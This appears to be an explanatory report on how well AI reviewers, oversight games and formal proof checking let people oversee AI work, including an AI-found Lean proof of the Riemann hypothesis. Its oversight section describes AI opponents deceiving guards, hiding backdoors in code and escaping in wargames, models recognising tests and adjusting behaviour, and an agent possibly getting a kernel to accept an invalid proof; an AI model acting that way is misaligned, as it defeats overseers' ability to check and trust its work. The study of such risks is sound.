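AI reviewers now find many flaws that people miss, but they also struggle as the work grows more complex. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A model five months older from the same family did so 47.7% of the time.

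Reviewers caught a smaller share of bugs as code changes got larger. The odds of catching a bug (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) fell to 0.59 times their former value with each standard deviation increase in size, measured on a logarithmic scale. A reviewer that catches 72% of bugs would catch about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger. Changes that mixed several kinds of files were also harder. On two very large company codebases, where a bug often cannot be seen in the changed lines alone, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

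Across all the models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and just 8% running code. In one case every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour.

Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems, which make code hard to change later (odds ratio 2.7), but worse at catching severe bugs (odds ratio 0.45). Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs and missed the other half, so they score 50% by construction. The AI caught 64.2% of the bugs they missed, which brings the total to 82.1%. To reach that total in practice, people would have to keep finding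 everything they found before and act on every correct AI comment.

A controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite casts doubt on this assumption. AI-written reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional severe ones, and they saved no time. The benchmark also does not measure how many of the AI's comments were wrong or useless, and such comments would add to a reviewer's workload.

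*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of individual review comments. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
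|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but raised more important points. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically clear. Each AI could raise at most five criticisms, while people averaged about nine per review, so having to choose which criticisms to make may have helped the AI reviewers. The scientists found that the AI reviewers often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over long files and exaggerated minor issues.

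About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. However, two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two criticisms from different people. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore offer less variety than its size suggests.

Different AI systems can still catch some of the errors that others miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when an overseer combines several reviews.

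People who check an AI's judgements may have a similar weakness. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, where the AI failed to report something it should have.

### When the overseen system is more capable

A checker may be much less capable than the system it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They gave AI models a score in each role using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The chance that the guard wins is

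p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the guard's score and H is the opponent's. If the scores are equal, the guard wins half the time. A guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

These scores measure skill at one game, not general capability. The model assumes that skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general capability, then levels off once extra capability no longer helps. The slope can differ between guards and opponents. Engels and colleagues estimated these lines for four games and calculated the guards' chances against an opponent 400 points ahead in general capability.

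| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than no oversight, even though it is by far the highest of the games, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a guard that acts at random almost never wins. More capable judges did better at debate while more capable debaters gained no advantage, which is more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from capability than guards did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

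The percentages are already based on the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose each point of capability adds one point of skill in either role, and the game favours guards enough that one has a 50% chance against an opponent 400 points more capable. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives the guard a 76% chance at each, or 58% overall. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 56%. Nesting helps only where guards already have an advantage. If the game favours neither side, splitting the 400 points into two steps lowers the chance from 9% to 6%.

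AI models played every role in these games, and the opponents deceived because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and describe this measure as imperfect. The calculation also treats each step as independent, although a flaw that one checker missed could weaken the next checker. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating the chance that a real system would escape oversight.

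### Properties that may not last

All of these methods depend on what an overseer can observe about an AI system, which may decrease over time. Taylor's *Loss of Oversight* (2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts, existing research and the institute's own analysis. According to the institute's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current methods largely work well, but they rely on properties of today's models that could disappear as developers change how they build them.

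Current models often reason in text that people and other AI systems can read. A critic can spot a plan to cheat in this text before the model acts on it. If developers adopt designs that reason in hidden internal states, the critic will have to judge the model mainly by its actions, which may look harmless until it is too late to intervene. Experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough if they did.

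Present methods also rely on models having limited ability to tell when they are being tested, but leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings instead, but Taylor judges that the more advanced techniques are not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other methods.

The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Because it rests largely on expert judgement, it is more useful for deciding which properties of oversight to monitor than for predicting when any of them will fail. The institute recommends that developers preserve the forms of oversight that work now and measure their risk of losing them. Many of these properties are not routinely tracked, so a company could lose some of its oversight without noticing.

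## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An AI critic or judge helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell its good advice from its bad. Mathematicians can avoid this problem through formal proof checking, in which they write a proof in a language that lets a small trusted program test every step. In November 2026, this method took about a day to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, although nobody had read the proof.

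The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood "trivial" series. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number.

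On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten seconds a line, one person would need almost 24 years of full-time work to read the code.

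### Why a longer proof is no harder to trust

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. Lean tests those steps with a small program called the kernel. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that no proof counts until the kernel has accepted it. The AI that wrote the proof can be unreliable without doing harm, because the kernel should reject its mistakes.

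A very short theorem shows how this works:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) (h : p) : r :=
  h2 (h1 h)
```

The first line is the statement that, for any three claims p, q and r, if p implies q (named h1), q implies r (h2), and p is true (h), then r is true. For example, p could be "this number is divisible by 12", q "it is divisible by 6" and r "it is divisible by 3".

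The second line is the proof. The kernel confirms that h1 needs p and that h supplies it, which gives q. It then confirms that h2 needs q, which gives r, the conclusion of the statement. If the second line were `h1 (h2 h)`, the kernel would reject it, because h2 needs q and h supplies only p.

A proof with a million steps needs a million such tests, but the tests do not get harder as the proof gets longer. Human referees tire and skip steps that look routine, so a longer proof gives them more chances to miss a gap. The kernel needs more computing time and memory to check a longer proof, but it is no less likely to catch a gap.

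People still have to examine the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms (what the proof assumes without proving) and the checker. The axioms matter because Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, shows that writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean accept any statement, true or false. Lean records each use as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms behind a theorem reveals the gap.

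### What the Lean community checked

Lean's users maintain a shared library called Mathlib. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The day after Alpöge's release, they certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers four questions:

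1. Is the statement right? Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before the proof existed.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
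4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A reader can judge the statement without knowing anything about the proof, but has to know conventions like this one.

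A doctored definition could have changed the statement's meaning, so Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical. One checker checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

### Rubinstein's checks and the shorter proof

Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, separately checked the proof on the university's servers, starting from the archive that Alpöge had published. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second, independently written checker called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results rely on. The only axioms those results use are Lean's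 three standard ones. The results include the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so the company's AI helped to test its own proof. This matters less than it would in an ordinary review, because the checking programs produced the results and anyone can repeat the checks without Claude.

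On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same statements, and all six checkers he ran accepted it. Because the new version reworks the same argument, it adds little independent evidence that the hypothesis is true.

It mainly benefits people who want to study the proof. At ten seconds a line, they could read it in about five weeks, though reading every line doesn't mean following the argument. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one. A shorter proof is therefore not always easier for a person, even if it is easier for a computer.

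### When the checker is wrong

Formal checking moves much of the overseer's trust to the kernel, and the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after another user reported it.

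The disproof had also passed nanoda, because a week-old version of that checker had an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) uses the case to question the value of second checkers. Paulson knew of no instance where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura gave a partial answer, reporting that an AI system specialised in security had since found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. But people had gone looking for those faults, and they were not errors in a proof submitted in good faith.

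By November Lean had a stronger defence, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it is reliable. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean's developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur. To be accepted, a false proof would now have to exploit separate faults in several programs.

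AI gives people a new reason to worry about such faults, since an agent told to prove a theorem might find it easier to get the kernel to accept an invalid proof than to find a valid one. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

### What mathematicians still do not know

If the proof is valid, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page draft guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered claims and proves none of them outright, so readers must still rely on the Lean code for those claims. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

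In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. That description is fair for someone who cannot run or interpret the checks, but this authority is unusually easy to test because others can rerun the same programs on the same file.

Proofs that people can read, by contrast, may contain errors. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

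### Stating the right theorem

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows any natural number looks right and compiles, but it is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

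Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because an AI can prove it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

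The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and uses definitions that many people had already examined. A longer statement gives the human overseer more to check, regardless of the proof's length. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

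A written proof can also differ from the formal one that supposedly confirms it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A mismatch does not undermine the Lean theorem, but it means the Lean check gives no assurance about the argument people will read.

### The Yang–Mills committee

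OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists put more of this burden on people. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the work. They wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that "the hard question is not whether the formal proof is valid" but whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

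The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the result after the submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A proof checker would not detect this, because missing credit does not affect whether a proof is valid.

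Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with standard ones on 3 November and reported on 25 November that they had finished checking the first submission. The Riemann check took a day. It was faster partly because Mathlib already had a trusted statement of the hypothesis, while the committee had to work out what would count as Yang–Mills theory. The committee also kept the proof private during the review, so outsiders could not help as they did with Alpöge's code. After criticism, it released the remaining material unassessed and said it would not delay future releases until physicists had agreed on a policy.

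### How far the method reaches beyond mathematics

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, a precise account of what it must do. The obstacle used to be the amount of work involved. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code.

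AI is removing much of that work. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Langley points out that a clumsy proof is usually good enough if the statement is right, though programmers may have to repair it whenever the code changes.

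Con-leche is itself verified software, yet on Mathlib it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But a proof checker has an unusually clear purpose, which is never to accept a false proof. A billing program's purpose is harder to write down, and if its specification left out refunds, a computer could prove that the faulty billing code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment was correct.

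Zietsman (2026) studied how well AI code reviewers find errors without a specification. In the first of three small experiments, Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run. The next two used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. The table shows how often each of four AI reviewers found each planted error in five attempts in the third experiment.

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
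|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses the wrong boundary for a gas-industry day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Allows an external cause of injury as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies the wrong weights when checking a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Miscalculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The diagnosis error breaks a medical coding rule that nobody could infer from the code, and all 20 reviews missed it. In all five attempts on the fuel reserves, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct. A human reviewer without aviation knowledge would have had no reason to object.

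Executable specifications, which are worked examples that the code must reproduce, caught every error in all three experiments. The comparison favored them, because Zietsman wrote the examples to expose errors whose location was already known. Such examples are also weaker than a formal proof, since they cover only the cases someone thought to include. The experiments used just 15 functions, so the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code.

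The second experiment accidentally gave better evidence that writing down the rules helps. The functions' descriptions originally stated the relevant conventions, so Claude could find the errors by comparing each function with its description. When Zietsman removed the conventions and ran the test again, Claude missed the same error in every attempt. The error was a method of estimating interest rates that bond traders would recognise as wrong.

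Someone who knows the field must still supply the rule, and may get it wrong or leave out an exception. Every later check would then confirm the wrong behaviour. To catch such mistakes, Zietsman proposes testing software with its users and watching how it performs in practice, but this may reveal a mistake only after the software has done some harm.
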